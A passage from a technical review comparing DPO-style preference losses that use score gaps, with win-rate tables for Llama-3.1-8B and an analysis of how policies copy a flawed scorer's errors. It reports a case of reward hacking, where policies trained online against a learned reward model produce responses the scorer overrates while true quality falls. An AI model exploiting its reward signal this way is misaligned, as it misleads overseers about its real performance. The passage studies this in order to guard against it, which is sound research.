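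Long responses can distort this fit because their summed log-probabilities vary more. The best-performing version, ULNM-DPO-WR, divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens and divides the whole difference by $q$. Unlike SimPO, it keeps the reference policy.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people recorded how strongly they preferred one response to another. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 compared each policy's answers with those of a DPO policy on two sets of prompts.

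| Method | Win rate over DPO, 400 prompts | Win rate over DPO, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin matching | 48.88% | 45.75% |
| ODPO | 55.50% | 52.81% |
| Target margin from preference strength | 58.13% | 54.75% |
| Same, with a learned scale | 59.38% | 55.81% |
| SimPO | 61.00% | 58.94% |
| Target margin with length normalisation | 62.00% | 56.56% |
| Same, with a learned scale (ULNM-DPO-WR) | 68.00% | 65.31% |

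The 65.31% is the better estimate because Khorasani and colleagues chose this version partly on its results for the 400 prompts. The estimate's 95% interval is 62.0% to 68.6%. This accounts for variation from the choice of prompts but not between training runs, since each method had one seed. On the 800 prompts, the learned scale added about 9 points with length normalisation but only 1 point without it.

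On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 judged the policies' answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-adjusted win rate was 21.62% for ULNM-DPO-WR, 17.83% for the same method without the learned scale, 16.39% for DPO and 15.30% for SimPO. This result matters because it comes from a different judge and adjusts for length.

Khorasani and colleagues did not exhaustively retune the rival methods. β-DPO, which came close to the best method in Rho's experiments, won only 8.69% of comparisons with DPO in their experiments, and its answers were more than twice as long. The low figures for margin matching and ODPO may also partly reflect unsuitable settings. Training the five pilot policies is an extra step that DPO does not need.

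### Copying the scorer's mistakes

The main objection to all these losses is that a policy trained to match a flawed score will learn its flaws. Losses that train the implicit margin to equal the score gap are the most vulnerable to this. Suppose the implicit margin for the example pair is again 0.7, the label is right and the true gap is 2, but the judge reverses the pair and reports a gap of −2. Such a loss would push the margin from 0.7 toward −2.

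| Loss | Push with the correct gap, 2 | Push with the reversed gap, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target margin | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Soft probability, or KL distance | 0.21 | −0.55 |
| Weight, $c=1.5$ | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Squared distance | 1.30 | −2.70 |

When the scorer rates the worse response higher, the soft probability and the squared distance train the policy to prefer that response. The target margin and the weight still take the direction of the preference from the label, so if the label is correct, the scorer's error only weakens training toward the better response. If the scorer also produced the label, the label is wrong too, and all four methods train the policy to prefer the worse response.

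Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that such mistakes matter. They trained a new reward model on the preference pairs and used it, instead of the true judge, to score responses generated during training. The KL version's win rate on familiar prompts fell from 78.6% to 57.3% for the 8B model and from 85.7% to 52.9% for the 70B model, well below offline DPO. The new model's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. A policy that generates new responses during training can learn to produce responses that the scorer overrates, so matching scores on a fixed dataset may be less harmful.

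Clipping limits the damage from extreme scores. Chittepu and colleagues cap their target margins at 10, and Viano and colleagues found that a penalty on extreme values of $m-ad$ improved RDPO for two models. Clipping doesn't change which response has the higher score, though. Soft targets help when the gap is small, because the target probability is then near 0.5, but a large gap in favour of the wrong response still gives a probability near 1. For example, the wrong answer about Zulu soldiers, with a reward gap of 6.2, would get a target probability of 0.998 at $a=1$.

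A learned noise scale weakens the training signal on types of prompt where the pilot policies fall short of the annotators' stated preferences. Those preferences may be noisy, or the prompts may be difficult and the annotators right, so Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that the scale measures annotation noise. Length normalisation removes one source of distortion from the implicit reward, but the policy can still learn to favour long answers if the scorer does.

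These safeguards mainly address random error, outliers and differences between prompts. They do not detect a bias shared by scores across the dataset. To detect one, a developer needs labels or scores from a source with different biases, and a loss in which the first scorer's scores cannot override them.

### What the experiments measured

| Method | Source of the gap in training | Judge of the trained policy | Main measures |
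|---|---|---|---|
| Margin matching | GPT-4 scores or Reddit votes | GPT-4 | Answer grades, reward accuracy, calibration, average implicit margin |
| RPO | Nemotron-4-340B-RM | The same reward model | Win rate, average reward |
| Margin-adaptive DPO | Reward model trained on human labels | Gemini 3 Flash | Net win rate |
| RDPO and ML-RDPO | GPT-4 scores | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Win rate |
| ULNM-DPO-WR | Strength of human preferences | Skywork-Reward-V2, GPT-4.1 | Win rate, average reward |

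Only the margin-matching experiments examine implicit margins after training, and they compare those margins with labels instead of score gaps. Chittepu and colleagues measured rank correlations with the score gaps for target margins and weights, and both improved the correlation slightly. This section has no comparable figure for soft probabilities or distance penalties, the two approaches designed to make the margins equal the score gaps.
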